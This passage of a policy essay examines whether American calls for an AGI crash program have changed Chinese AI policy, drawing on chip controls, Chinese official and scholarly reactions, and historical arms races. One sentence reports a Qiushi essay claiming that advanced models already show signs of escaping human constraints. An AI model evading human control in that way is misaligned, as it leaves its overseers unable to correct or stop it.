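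Chinese companies make up part of the difference by using their chips efficiently. Many of their models activate only some of their parameters for each piece of text, which reduces the computation needed to run them. The companies also store the numbers inside a model less precisely, so that it needs less memory. American companies use these methods too, but Chan says they are much more central to Chinese research because Chinese companies have little choice.

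### What China owes to American models

Chinese companies have also used American models to train their own. In April 2025 the House Select Committee on China (2025) accused DeepSeek of training its model on material it had unlawfully obtained from American models, and cited reports that the company used tens of thousands of Nvidia chips. In their joint report of November 2026, the two committees find that "much of the PRC's apparent progress" rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and they cite federal investigations into Chinese developers that used fraudulent accounts to collect the models' outputs.

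The public evidence allows little more precision than "much." Measuring the share that comes from American outputs would require training the same model with and without them and comparing the results. Chinese companies could do that but have no reason to publish what they find. Chan accepts that the campaigns are serious but doesn't think they fully explain China's progress, because distillation can improve a model only so far and American researchers recognize real innovations in Chinese papers. In 2022, as many as half of the researchers represented at a leading AI conference were Chinese.

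The size of the share matters because a company that learns mainly from a rival's outputs can stay close behind quite cheaply but will find it difficult to get in front. If the committees are right, China is less of a threat to take the lead than the six-month gap suggests, and Washington could widen that gap without a crash program by stopping the copying.

### Two readings of Chinese policy

Chan told Congress that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI". He thinks they want AI as a general-purpose technology that makes the rest of the economy more productive, and that China is running its own races in efficiency, adoption, and robots and other machines. Eric Schmidt, who had joined Hendrycks and Wang in warning of sabotage in March 2025, made a similar argument with the analyst Selina Xu that August. They worried that Silicon Valley was fixated on AGI while China was using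 existing AI.

China's habit of giving models away is good evidence for this reading. USCC's *Two Loops* says China has gone "all in" on open source, and counts more than 100,000 models that developers have adapted from Alibaba's Qwen family. A government that saw its best models as the start of a decisive military advantage would probably not let foreigners download them. The joint House report says Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to the most advanced ones. Officials may have started to see these models differently, or they may simply want foreign customers to pay.

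A weakness of this reading, which its supporters partly admit, is that China may be neglecting AGI because it lacks the means rather than the interest. Chan attributes China's priorities to a shortage of chips and capital as well as to policy, and Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* likewise says China is competing "on a different axis" because it recognizes its own constraints. If chips are the only obstacle, a few million imported H200s or a working EUV machine could change Beijing's policy without any change in its ambitions.

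The two House committees see a state-backed campaign to catch up and take over markets. They say leading Chinese developers bear heavy losses with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidized computing. They also quote researchers at a state academy who want to combine "low-cost technology exports" with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding" so that foreign users depend on Chinese AI. The title of USCC's November 2026 chapter on AI, "Silicon to Sovereignty", uses similar language.

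This does show that the Chinese state wants its companies near the frontier. But the committees write that America is "racing to build 'Super Intelligence'" while Beijing uses stolen intelligence "to close the gap". In their account, China wants market share and foreign dependence on its products. An American can reasonably want to stop that, but it is not what Helberg meant by a race to AGI.

The two readings are therefore closer than their supporters' tone suggests. Another Brookings piece, *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), also describes Chinese AI innovation as driven by state planning. The state backs the industry, wants it to be independent of American suppliers and helps it sell abroad. Supporters of both readings could accept all of that, and they differ mainly over how much of a threat it is. Neither side has produced a Chinese policy document that commits the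 state to reaching AGI first.

### Whether a crash program exists

There is no public evidence of a Chinese crash program for AGI. The lithography effort is state-led and urgent, but its purpose is to make chips. AI Plus is about adopting AI. Zhipu does aim for AGI, but it is a company that funded its plan by selling shares.

The Chinese government could be hiding an AGI project. The EUV project went on for years before Reuters described it, so a lack of news is weaker evidence that no AGI project exists than it would be in a more open country. Computing power would be harder to hide. If the United States has six times as much capacity as China, an American company with a fifth of the American total has 1.2 times as much as all Chinese firms combined. A secret program that tried to match such a company through computing power alone would need more chips than all those firms have, and Alibaba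 and DeepSeek would notice the loss. Their leaders complain publicly about a shortage of chips, as Feith points out, but American controls are enough to explain it. A small secret program remains possible, as does one that relies on stolen models, and either might be useful to Beijing. A Chinese equivalent of the project the commission proposed seems unlikely for now.

That leaves the possibility that American calls changed Chinese policy in some lesser way. The main Chinese steps can be set against the events that might have prompted them:

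| Chinese step | Date | Possible prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Drive to recruit chip experts from abroad | 2019 | American pressure on the Netherlands (2018), Huawei's blacklisting (2019) |
| Politburo calls for attention to general AI | April 2023 | Chip controls (October 2022), ChatGPT (November 2022) |
| "AI Plus" announced | March 2024 | GPT-4 (March 2023), tighter chip controls (October 2023) |
| Third round of the chip fund | May 2024 | Tighter chip controls (October 2023) |
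| Xi's Politburo session on self-reliance in AI | April 2025 | The commission's call (November 2024), tighter chip controls (December 2024), DeepSeek's model (January 2025) |
| 15th Five-Year Plan | March 2026 | Years of chip controls, the Genesis Mission (November 2025) |
| Zhipu's AGI plan | July 2026 | Anthropic's Mythos Preview (April 2026), Zhipu's own share sale |

The first four steps came before the commission's call. Xi's session in April 2025 is the step most likely to have been a response to it, but the chip controls and DeepSeek's success were both more recent. The session also seems to fit the controls better, because Xi asked for chips and software that foreigners couldn't cut off. If he had been alarmed mainly by an American plan to build AGI, he would more likely have asked for AGI.

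The call might still have added to the pressure. A Chinese official who already wanted domestic chips could have used the commission's report to argue for more money, and outsiders would see only a larger chip budget. But the export controls are enough to explain that budget, and nothing in the public record requires the report as a further cause. Chan thinks the controls slowed Chinese AI in the short run but sped up Chinese chipmaking, perhaps permanently. If so, the American policy that most intensified the race was the controls, which Washington adopted two years before the commission called for a Manhattan Project.

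## Whether Beijing treats American calls as a signal

A call for a crash program does no harm by itself, so it can change Chinese policy only if Chinese officials take it as evidence of what the United States will do. Chip controls, by contrast, hurt Chinese companies whatever Beijing thinks of Washington's motives. Chinese officials have good reason to doubt such calls, because Washington produces recommendations, speeches and slogans all year and most of them never become policy.

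### Cheap talk and costly signals

Cheap talk is a message that requires no sacrifice to send and doesn't commit the sender to anything. A government might say it was racing because it was determined to build AGI first, or because its politicians only wanted to sound tough on China, so the statement doesn't help a listener tell which is true. A costly signal does help, because it requires a sacrifice that a government wouldn't make if it didn't mean what it said.

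In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways a government can make its signals credible. It sinks costs when it spends money up front that it can't recover whatever happens next, for example by mobilizing troops. It ties its hands when it makes a public commitment that would be politically painful to abandon, so the commitment hurts it only if it backs down. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, even though this brings a greater risk of war.

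An American crash program could signal commitment in two ways. Money spent on a data center is a sunk cost, and a president who had campaigned on beating China to AGI would find it awkward to accept a pause. President Trump has promised AI dominance many times. But he has also loosened chip export controls without obviously losing support among his own voters, so the promise doesn't seem to constrain him much.

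Fearon was writing about governments that want their rivals to believe them. The commission was advising Congress and had no particular reason to bluff Beijing, so its advice might be more believable than a threat. But Chinese officials would learn from it only which policies the commissioners favored, and the commissioners don't control the budget.

Suppose, for illustration, that Beijing thinks there is a 20% chance that Washington will run a crash program. Suppose also that a hawkish commission would recommend a program in 60% of the futures where one happens and 50% of the futures where none does. Out of 100 possible futures, the recommendation would appear in 12 of the 20 with a program and 40 of the 80 without one. After seeing it, Beijing should raise its estimate from 20% to 12 in 52, or about 23%.

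The same calculation works for other American acts. The percentages in the second and third columns are guesses, and only their rough order matters:

| American act | Chance of it if a program is coming | Chance of it if not | Beijing's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large appropriation for AGI | 80% | 5% | 80% |
| Executive order like Genesis | 60% | 30% | 33% |
| Cabinet member's slogan | 70% | 50% | 26% |
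| New chip rule | 80% | 60% | 25% |
| Advisory report | 60% | 50% | 23% |

An appropriation reveals the most about American intentions because it needs majorities in both houses of Congress and uses money that could go to other programs. It is also hard to reverse, because contractors and local politicians will fight to keep the spending once it starts. An executive order carries presidential authority, but the president can revoke it with another order. Energy Secretary Chris Wright's phrase "Manhattan Project 2" reveals something about the administration's outlook, but he used it at Oak Ridge, where the audience was sure to like the comparison.

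The chip rule's low position is a little misleading. Washington has restricted chips since 2022 without starting a crash program, so another rule is weak evidence that one is coming. But the rule reduces American companies' sales, so it is strong evidence that the United States will accept losses to hold China back. A Chinese official deciding how much to spend on domestic chips would probably care more about that willingness than about the chance of a crash program.

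The advisory report raises Beijing's estimate only from 20% to 23%, because a hawkish commission was quite likely to write something of the kind anyway. A change that small would sway only a government already close to its threshold for racing. Repeated calls could matter more. If Beijing heard five independent calls, each as informative as the commission's, its estimate would rise to about 38%. But American advocates read and quote one another, so the fifth call adds much less than the first.

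### What Chinese officials answer

Chinese officials do not seem to have responded to the AGI recommendation specifically. *时隔7年访华，美反华机构竟抱怨：被中方冷落了* (2026), an article on the Shanghai news site 观察者网, calls the commission anti-China and cites its 2024 report as an example of its hostility. The article mentions the report's proposal to end China's permanent normal trade relations with the United States, but not the AGI program, which was the commission's first recommendation. It appeared 20 months after the report, and the immediate coverage may have been different.

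The Genesis Mission doesn't seem to have drawn a notable official protest either. When American officials began saying "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in September 2026, China's foreign ministry responded politely. A spokesperson said China "attaches importance to the U.S. position and respects the U.S. formulation", according to ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The spokesperson added that the two countries' leaders had just discussed AI in depth, and that all parties could talk further and seek consensus.

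State media covered the Super Intelligence Force just as calmly. When Trump first promised an "AI force" on 19 September, the state news agency Xinhua translated "force" as 部队, the word for a military unit. Two weeks later, Xinhua reported the creation of the Super Intelligence Force using 工作组, or "working group". A Chinese reader would have accurately pictured something closer to a committee than an army. The second report included Trump's aim of keeping the United States in the lead and a list of the members, without criticism.

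Officials used much harsher language when Americans accused or threatened Chinese companies. In April 2026 a foreign ministry spokesperson called American claims about AI laboratories' intellectual property "utterly groundless" (Xinhua's *China urges US to stop technological coercion*, 2026). In July, when senior American officials talked of punishing Chinese firms for distillation, the commerce ministry called such threats a typical form of "AI hegemony" (Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop threatening sanctions against Chinese AI firms*). The foreign ministry also rejected an advisory in which the NSA, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency accused six Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation (Stan's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, 2026).

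Beijing used its angriest language in response to a remark by Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, that Chinese companies in AI, semiconductors and biotechnology were legitimate targets for espionage. The commerce ministry said he had exposed "the bandit logic of hegemony in broad daylight" and threatened to use China's Counter-Espionage Law, according to Xinhua's *China slams U.S. espionage against Chinese enterprises* (2026).

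Ellis's remark counts against the idea that states ignore words. He gave up nothing by making it, yet it drew a far stronger response than an executive order launching a national AI program. But he was describing spying on Chinese targets that he said was already happening. Beijing seems to react mainly to harm aimed at Chinese companies, regardless of what the United States gives up by acting. A call for an American program doesn't target any Chinese company, which may be why it gets so little attention.

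Public protests are weak evidence, because a ministry can call something banditry and then drop the matter, or say nothing while it changes its plans. Export restrictions are better evidence because they cost Chinese exporters sales. On 3 December 2024, the day after Washington tightened its chip controls, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, metals used in chips and weapons. In the autumn of 2025, ten days after Washington extended its export blacklist to companies' majority-owned subsidiaries, China announced sweeping controls on rare earths.

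| American act | Chinese public response |
|---|---|
| The commission's call, November 2024 | No known reply to the AGI proposal |
| Tighter chip controls, December 2024 | Ban on exports of three metals |
| Wider export blacklist, September 2025 | Controls on rare earths |
| Threatened sanctions on AI firms, July 2026 | Condemned as "AI hegemony" |
| CIA official's remark, September 2026 | Condemned as "bandit logic" |
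| "Super intelligence" as official term, September 2026 | "Respects" the term |
| Super Intelligence Force, October 2026 | Plain news report |

No call for a crash program is known to have led to anything like the export bans, but that doesn't mean Chinese leaders ignored the calls. Officials may have missed the recommendation among 31 others, or noticed it and guessed correctly that Congress wouldn't act. They may also have taken it seriously and kept quiet, since a government secretly planning a matching program would have no reason to complain publicly about the American one. The polite responses of September and October 2026 came just after a summit that both governments wanted to look successful.

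### The commission's visit

In July 2026 the commission tested its standing in China by sending a delegation to Beijing, Shanghai and Hangzhou, its first visit to the country since 2019. Its chair, Randall Schriver, said the purpose was to understand the relationship rather than reset it. The commissioners had asked to meet officials, think tanks and leading figures in AI, robotics and biotechnology.

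Chinese officials and scholars met the visiting US Congress advisers, but the biggest technology companies did not. "We were not able to secure many of the meetings we sought," said Michael Kuiken, the vice chair who had proposed the AGI recommendation, calling this "itself a data point". *Chinese tech firms' 'snub' to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution* (Razdan, 2026) reports that analysts saw the refusals as part of an increasingly selective Chinese approach to AI diplomacy. The visit also came at a bad moment, as the United States was accusing the Chinese developer Moonshot AI of improperly using Anthropic's models.

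Denis Simon, who has long studied Chinese technology, said that China sees the commission as a policy participant rather than a neutral fact-finding body. According to 观察者网, he said that letting executives speak frankly to the commissioners would be risky for Beijing and bring little strategic benefit. David Zhang, an analyst at the research firm Trivium China, said that anything an executive told the commission might appear in its annual report and become a reason for the next round of restrictions.

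Simon's account suggests that Chinese officials distrust the commission's findings but think its proposals can become law. In 2025 the foreign ministry said the commission was ideologically biased and had no credibility, and called its reports disinformation, according to 观察者网. If officials believed only that, they would have no reason to fear what the commissioners might write. If they also think the proposals can become law, they would give a recommendation somewhat more weight than the 23% example implies.

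But the proposals they fear appear to be about trade and technology controls. *The Uninvited Inspectors* (Wang, 2026), a short illustrated item on the state-run site China Economic Net, identifies the commission by its 2025 call for tighter export controls and more sanctions. Zhang also spoke of restrictions. Neither mentioned an American race to AGI, though by then the commission had stopped publicly discussing one.

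The Chinese embassy in Washington welcomed the commission's trip to China and said it hoped the visit would help Americans see the country more objectively. Li (2026) reports in *US congressional group plans annual visits to China after trade trip* that the commission intends to return at least once a year. Its delegation discussed AI, among other subjects, but neither side has said whether anyone brought up the proposed AGI Manhattan Project.

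### How Chinese scholars read the Force

Scholars can say more than ministries, and two of them disagreed in October 2026 about what the new American vocabulary meant. Liu Dian, a researcher at Fudan University's China Institute, told China's state radio that the change of name meant no real change in American AI strategy. Liu saw it as political mobilization, with the White House trying to shift public attention from what AI does and what might go wrong to whether the United States would lead the next revolution in productivity. Liu thought this shift would help justify larger investments.

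Liu did see a contest with other countries, but over who defines the technology. Whoever controls the concepts and standards can more easily turn its own practices into international rules. Liu also took a fairly benign view of the Force. Bringing several agencies together under the president might alert the White House earlier to conflicts between safety testing, industry and the public interest.

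*从“人工智能”到“超级智能”* (From "Artificial Intelligence" to "Super Intelligence"), Mei Yang's 2026 article for the Greater Bay Area Review, comes much closer to the reaction critics fear. Mei argues that the United States is turning AI from a commercial industry into a national strategic project, and calls the new term a signal to "international competitors" as well as to Americans. In Mei's account, AI now depends on chips, electricity, manufacturing and military demand, so whole national systems are competing, not just companies.

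Mei did not take the name at face value, noting that superintelligence doesn't exist yet and that Trump's order kept the old legal definition of AI while his science adviser worked on a new one. Much of the article is about American domestic politics. Mei thinks the administration wanted to protect the industry from public anger about jobs, privacy and data centers' electricity use, and that by treating superintelligence as a future danger, officials could promise to manage it later without slowing companies now.

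The Force impressed Mei more than it impressed American reporters. Mei compared it to a common practice in the Chinese government, where a senior leader takes charge of a special group drawn from several departments and gives it a national task. In China such a group may well have money and power behind it. The American Force has neither of its own, so a reader who judges it by Chinese experience is likely to overestimate it. Beijing could therefore mistake an American gesture that took little commitment for a serious one.

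Chinese readers could also find plenty of evidence that the gestures committed the US government to little. On the day of the renaming order, the heads of several American technology companies went to the White House and signed a safety accord that Trump called "morally binding". The financial outlet 券商中国 relayed a Reuters report that the accord was one page long, with no details and no means of enforcement. An official who read that report and Mei's article would have had reason to doubt that the White House was organizing a wartime effort.

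The editors' introduction to Mei's article predicts that the two countries will compete and cooperate at the same time, each trying to hold back the other's development while both try to prevent dangers. It adds that the initiative will go to the country that first turns its advantage in AI into national strategic capability. This could equally be used to argue for a larger Chinese state effort or for continuing with AI Plus.

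Two scholars can't represent the Chinese leadership, and both were speaking in public, where what they can say is limited. But they show that well-informed people in China can see the same American act as a serious signal or as domestic politics.

### Whether a state program looks different

Much depends on whether Chinese leaders would treat an American government program differently from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google doing the same work. Adam Tooze, a historian at Columbia University, objects to comparing the AI race to the Manhattan Project, which makes the two sound alike. In *不，人工智能竞赛不是当代的“曼哈顿计划”* ("No, the AI race is not today's Manhattan Project") (Tooze, 2026), a column in the Chinese business magazine Caixin, he points out that AI grew out of the private sector, from the technical and commercial logic behind search engines and advertising algorithms. He considers this what is truly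 new about the threat, given how much AI matters to geopolitics.

Tooze thinks people invoke the Manhattan Project to create urgency and drama, but also some reassurance, and that this gives a sanitized picture of the danger. The comparison may be reassuring partly because the original project had a government in charge, a definite goal and an end. Nobody in Washington decided to start the current race the way Roosevelt decided to build a bomb. If Tooze is right, a Chinese official looking for the decision that began the American effort won't find one, and no American president could call the effort off with a single order.

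His argument gives some support to people who think the calls don't matter, because the companies were competing long before the commission met. But it also suggests that the calls could change the race if they led a government to take over the work, giving it the single purpose and single commander that the private race lacks.

A state program would also hide things that Beijing can now see. American companies publish prices, release models and tell investors how many chips they are buying, because they want customers. Chinese developers have also trained their own models on the outputs of American ones, as the House committees complain. If a defense program kept its best models to itself, China would know less about American progress and lose a cheap way of keeping up. Both losses would give China more reason to start its own program, even if the American program was no further ahead than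 the companies had been. Companies can have the same effect, to a smaller extent, by releasing their strongest models only to selected partners.

On the other hand, Beijing may already regard American AI companies as part of the state. Mei describes a growing symbiosis in which companies need the government's help with chips, land, energy and military contracts, and adopt its language in return. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has started calling data centers "super intelligence factories". China's own companies have state shareholders and follow national plans, so Chinese officials may expect American companies to serve their government too. If they do, an American move to nationalize AI would surprise them less than Americans might think.

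In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a paper from the research group Forethought, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson conclude that merging the West's AGI projects would end the race between Western companies, but that the effect on the race with China is unclear. A single project might slow down to work on safety if it had a comfortable lead, or it might speed up with government backing, and China might do the same in response. They are also unsure about security, since one project might be easier to guard but could attract larger attacks sooner. They tentatively oppose a merger, mainly because it would put too much power in one place.

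Uncertainty about China seems justified. Beijing's reaction would depend on whether a state program replaced the race between American companies or added to it. If Washington merged five competing companies into one project that moved more slowly and admitted inspectors, Chinese leaders might prefer it. If it kept the companies racing and added a secret military project with first claim on chips, they would have more reason to worry than before. The commission proposed contracts with the companies and priority for their supplies, which is closer to the second arrangement, though it didn't ask for secrecy.

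### Talks about the same technology

While Americans were calling for a race, the US and Chinese governments were negotiating about AI. Both had signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in November 2023, and their officials held a first round of talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. On 16 November 2024, three days before the commission's report, President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons.

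There was less diplomacy in 2025, and it was more competitive. On 23 July, the Trump administration published an AI plan called *Winning the Race*. Three days later in Shanghai, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organization for AI cooperation. American race talk made it easier for China to present itself as the reasonable party. But China had been promoting its own ideas for global AI governance since 2023, so it didn't need the American plan to prompt it. When Trump and Xi met in South Korea that October, they dealt mostly with trade. Afterward, the US suspended the blacklist rule and China suspended the rare earth controls.

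Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* reported in September 2026 that, after Xi's visit to the United States, Washington had announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents. The announcement came after Trump had promised an AI force but before he created it, so the force's creation can't have prompted the dialogue.

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, and in the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted that no written statement released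 after the talks included that agreement.

That month, the party journal *Qiushi* published the essay warning that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The essay also said the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. The post *Trump on superintelligence* quotes Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, who called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

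American talk of superintelligence may have encouraged this engagement. A Chinese leader who thinks of AI as better factory software has little reason to discuss human survival with an American president, but hearing Americans say for two years that machines may soon outthink everyone gives that leader more reason to ask what happens if they do. If so, the calls made China take the technology more seriously, and one result was greater caution.

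The sequence does not prove this. The formal dialogue came almost two years after the commission's report. By then, models had become much better at cyberattacks, and Chinese companies had built powerful models of their own and could see some of the dangers directly. The leaders also had trade reasons to meet, and AI was an obvious subject once they did. Any of these could explain the dialogue even if the calls had no effect.

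Calls for a Manhattan Project are also an unlikely source of Beijing's caution, because they are mainly about the advantage of reaching AGI first. The *Qiushi* essay and the Chinese account of the Shenzhen talks focus on losing control, the danger that safety researchers and some company executives had been warning about. If American statements changed minds in Beijing, those warnings seem more likely than the commission's recommendation to have led to talks, although Chinese officials could have heard both at once.

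The United States and China could each bargain in good faith over incidents and nuclear weapons and still build AI as fast as they can, so engagement does not show that rivalry has eased. A country that thinks it is behind may want rules that slow down the leader while it tries to catch up. The United States may want rules against dangerous uses that leave its own lead intact.

The agreements have required little more sacrifice than the calls. Neither government has given up computing power, admitted inspectors or paused a training run to keep a promise made in Shenzhen. The American rule on overseas data centers took effect in the same month. American chipmakers will lose some sales because of it, so Chinese officials have better evidence that Washington means to hold them back than that it means to cooperate.

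## How rivals answered earlier crash programs

Chinese officials' public statements are a poor guide to their private decisions, and historians may wait decades to see the records of those decisions. For some older rivalries, historians have already seen much of the private record, so they can compare what a government knew about its rival's program with what it did next, and consider whether it had other reasons to act.

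### The atomic bomb

American scientists wanted a bomb because they feared that Hitler would get one first. But in June 1942 Hitler decided against an all-out effort. According to *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022), his armaments minister, Albert Speer, and the German physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war. Germany also needed the workers and materials for other weapons.

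The Americans did not learn this for more than two years. The Atomic Heritage Foundation's *The Race for the Bomb* recounts that in November 1944 the physicist Samuel Goudsmit, who led an American mission investigating German nuclear work, concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one soon. The United States was still fighting Japan, but the main reason for starting the project had gone. The project continued, and tested a bomb eight months after Goudsmit's finding. The Bulletin's article accepts that the scientists were right to call for a crash program in 1942, given how little they knew.

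The Soviet Union, an American ally, did match the American program. In *David Holloway’s Interview* (Atomic Heritage Foundation, 2018), Holloway, the leading Western historian of the Soviet bomb, describes how slowly Moscow reacted. In the summer of 1941, British physicists reported to their government that 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium would make a bomb, and that producing it might take two or three years. A Soviet spy got the report to Moscow that October, but nobody acted on it. The German army was approaching the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap.

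American and British secrecy then exposed the work a second time. Georgy Flerov, a physicist and Soviet air force lieutenant, noticed that articles on nuclear fission had disappeared from foreign journals. He concluded that both the Germans and the Western Allies must be working on a bomb, and in 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet program, according to the Linda Hall Library. An encyclopedia entry, *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*, mentions a series of such letters to scientists and officials. The silence was a fairly credible sign of secret work, because physicists don't usually stop publishing in a new field for two years without a good reason.

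On 28 September 1942 Stalin signed a decree ordering the Academy of Sciences to set up a laboratory and report by the following April on whether a uranium bomb or uranium fuel was possible. (The Wilson Center Digital Archive lists it as *Decree No. 2352 cc of Ukrainian State Committee of Defence* (1942), but the committee was Soviet, not Ukrainian.) It isn't clear which warning prompted him to act. Högselius and Klüppelberg, in *Bomb geographies*, emphasize intelligence about British and American work, while Holloway points to a report about German work.

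The Soviet project stayed small even as Moscow learned more. Its scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, read the British report in the autumn of 1942 and found it convincing. Two years later, he told Beria that foreign work had reached a colossal scale and that the Soviet effort was still "completely unsatisfactory" (Kurchatov, 1944, *Letter, Igor V. Kurchatov, Director of the Soviet Nuclear Program*). In May 1945 the two men asked for about 400 more people for his laboratory. By then Soviet agents inside the Manhattan Project were supplying details of the plutonium bomb, and they soon reported that the Americans would test it around 10 July. The test took place on 16 July.

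At the Potsdam conference later that month, President Truman hinted to Stalin that he had a powerful new weapon. Three Soviet officials present remembered Stalin saying their own project would have to go faster, but he is not known to have ordered anything until after Hiroshima. On 20 August, two weeks after the bombing, he created a Special Committee under Beria to build a bomb. His order, *Soviet State Defense Committee Edict No. GKO-9887ss/op* (1945, Wilson Center Digital Archive), gave the committee its own budget and barred other agencies from asking about the work. By 1951 the program involved more than 600,000 people, many of them mining uranium in East Germany.

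The end of the war freed people and money, which could explain part of the increase. But Germany surrendered in early May, and Kurchatov and Beria's request that month was still modest. The difference in August was that the Americans had shown the weapon worked and had used it. Holloway thinks Stalin would have wanted a bomb anyway, so Hiroshima probably sped up the Soviet program more than it changed the program's aim.

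For nearly four years, Moscow had much better information than a public call could provide, yet it set up only a laboratory. Expecting a commission's recommendation to set off a Chinese crash program therefore requires explaining why Beijing would react so much faster. One possible explanation is that China, unlike the Soviet Union at the time, is not fighting off an invasion.

In 1946, while the Soviet crash program was under way, Stalin told a British journalist that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves. Houghton recounts that American officials, scientists and military leaders thought the Soviets could not have a bomb before 1953. The Soviets tested one in August 1949, two years later than they had planned. Beijing's calm about American calls for an AGI Manhattan Project is therefore compatible with a large secret response, although China's shortage of chips makes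 one harder to carry out.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". American analysts spent the next four years trying to work out how many he would have by about the middle of 1961:

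| Source of the figure | Soviet ICBMs, about mid-1961 |
|---|---|
| Intelligence estimate, December 1957 | Up to 500 |
| Intelligence estimate, February 1960 | 140–200 ready to launch |
| Air Force intelligence chief, February 1960 | 185 ready to launch |
| Intelligence estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 launchers |
| Air Force intelligence chief, September 1961 | About 50 launchers |
| Actual number | 4 |

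The United States had about 40. Even the lowest figure from February 1960 was 35 times too high.

The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) includes a 1968 internal review by Howard Stoertz, an agency official. The analysts could follow Soviet missile tests quite well, but they had no good way to see factories or launch sites. They decided that a lack of firm evidence of deployed missiles did not mean there were none. They would rather have given no numbers, but American defense planners needed some. Kuiken reasoned much the same way when he urged his fellow commissioners to assume that China could surprise them.

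In the February 1960 estimate *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, most US intelligence agencies agreed that the Soviets had no crash program and thought one was unlikely, partly because it would tend to provoke American countermeasures. Only the Air Force's intelligence chief dissented, arguing that Moscow wanted decisive superiority. Although the majority credited Khrushchev with restraint, they still greatly overestimated his forces.

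Drawing on new intelligence, the agencies concluded in *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) that in about 1958 Soviet leaders had chosen to build only a few of their first, cumbersome ICBMs while they developed a better one. Meanwhile, the Soviets had built some 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them aimed at Europe. The Americans had correctly judged that the Soviets were building missiles in large numbers but had mistaken which kind. Helberg may have made a similar mistake about China, which has a crash program for chips rather than AGI.

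Fear of a missile gap clearly encouraged the American buildup, but by how much is harder to judge. The forum essay *Are you really in a race?* suggests that it brought ICBMs forward by about five years. That seems too long, because the essay's timeline includes a failed American test in June 1957, two months before the Soviet success. The United States already had a missile program, and the scare made it larger and more urgent. The buildup continued after the fear proved mistaken, and by 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles in silos.

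Domestic politics also sustained belief in the missile gap. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* finds that John F. Kennedy consistently misdescribed the trend while running for president. But at the time of the election, the secret estimate still projected 140 to 200 Soviet missiles for the following summer, so he was exaggerating a danger the intelligence agencies also believed in.

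Khrushchev's boasts about Soviet missiles are the best evidence that talk can intensify a race. The boasts required no resources, but they helped persuade the richer United States to outbuild the Soviet Union. Americans found them credible because they had just seen Sputnik overhead and had no way to count Soviet missiles.

The Soviet reaction to the American buildup is less certain. On 21 October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, said in a speech that the United States was far ahead. *Are you really in a race?* describes two Soviet nuclear tests, including the largest ever, as the immediate response. But Khrushchev had announced the largest one on 17 October, so the speech can't have caused it. The essay suggests more cautiously that the speech humiliated him and may have contributed to the Cuban missile crisis a year later. The Soviet ICBM force did grow rapidly in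 the mid-1960s. American pressure probably contributed to that growth, but so did the arrival of the better missile, which Soviet leaders had been waiting for since 1958.

### Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative

On 23 March 1983 President Reagan announced a plan to develop defenses that could destroy Soviet missiles in flight, which became known as the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or Star Wars. SDI had no organization until the following year, and some of its proposed weapons, such as lasers in orbit, did not exist. Reagan's announcement is therefore the closest of these cases to an American AGI announcement, though it came from a president rather than an advisory commission.

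Many Americans later credited SDI with helping to win the Cold War by confronting the Soviet Union with a contest it couldn't afford. For years nobody could test this properly because, as Podvig (2013) notes, most Soviet memoirs were ambiguous enough to support almost any view. Researchers then gained access to the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser on the defense industry to the Communist Party's Central Committee. *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* uses them to reconstruct what Moscow decided.

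After Reagan's speech, Soviet leaders immediately accused him of trying to take away their ability to retaliate. In August 1983 they proposed a treaty banning weapons in space, but they had been working toward one before the speech. Internally, the Soviet government did very little in response. The commission that oversaw the defense industry held about 20 meetings in the third quarter of 1983, and none dealt with anything that could be linked to the speech.

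The Soviet government reacted much faster to hardware. In November 1984, two weeks after the United States tested an antisatellite missile for the second time that year, it approved Kontakt, a similar weapon for its own fighter aircraft. The American missile was not part of SDI.

The Soviet defense industry saw an opportunity, but at first it proposed little that was new. A commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov had found that even prototypes of beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000, but internal reports still recommended continuing the research. In July 1985, more than two years after Reagan's speech, the leadership approved two large packages of missile defense and space projects, called D-20 and SK-1000. It wanted to have the technology ready by 1995 in case the country needed a defense system, but did not commit to deploying one.

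On paper this was a matching program comparable in scale to the American one. But most of the projects were older than SDI, and the ministries had bundled in nearly everything they were doing in space, including the Mir space station. Podvig thinks this was probably a way to secure money. The fate of the main weapons shows how little of the package became a new arms program:

| Soviet project | Start | What became of it |
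|---|---|---|
| Skif, a laser in orbit | 1976 | Sped up in 1985, stopped by September 1987 |
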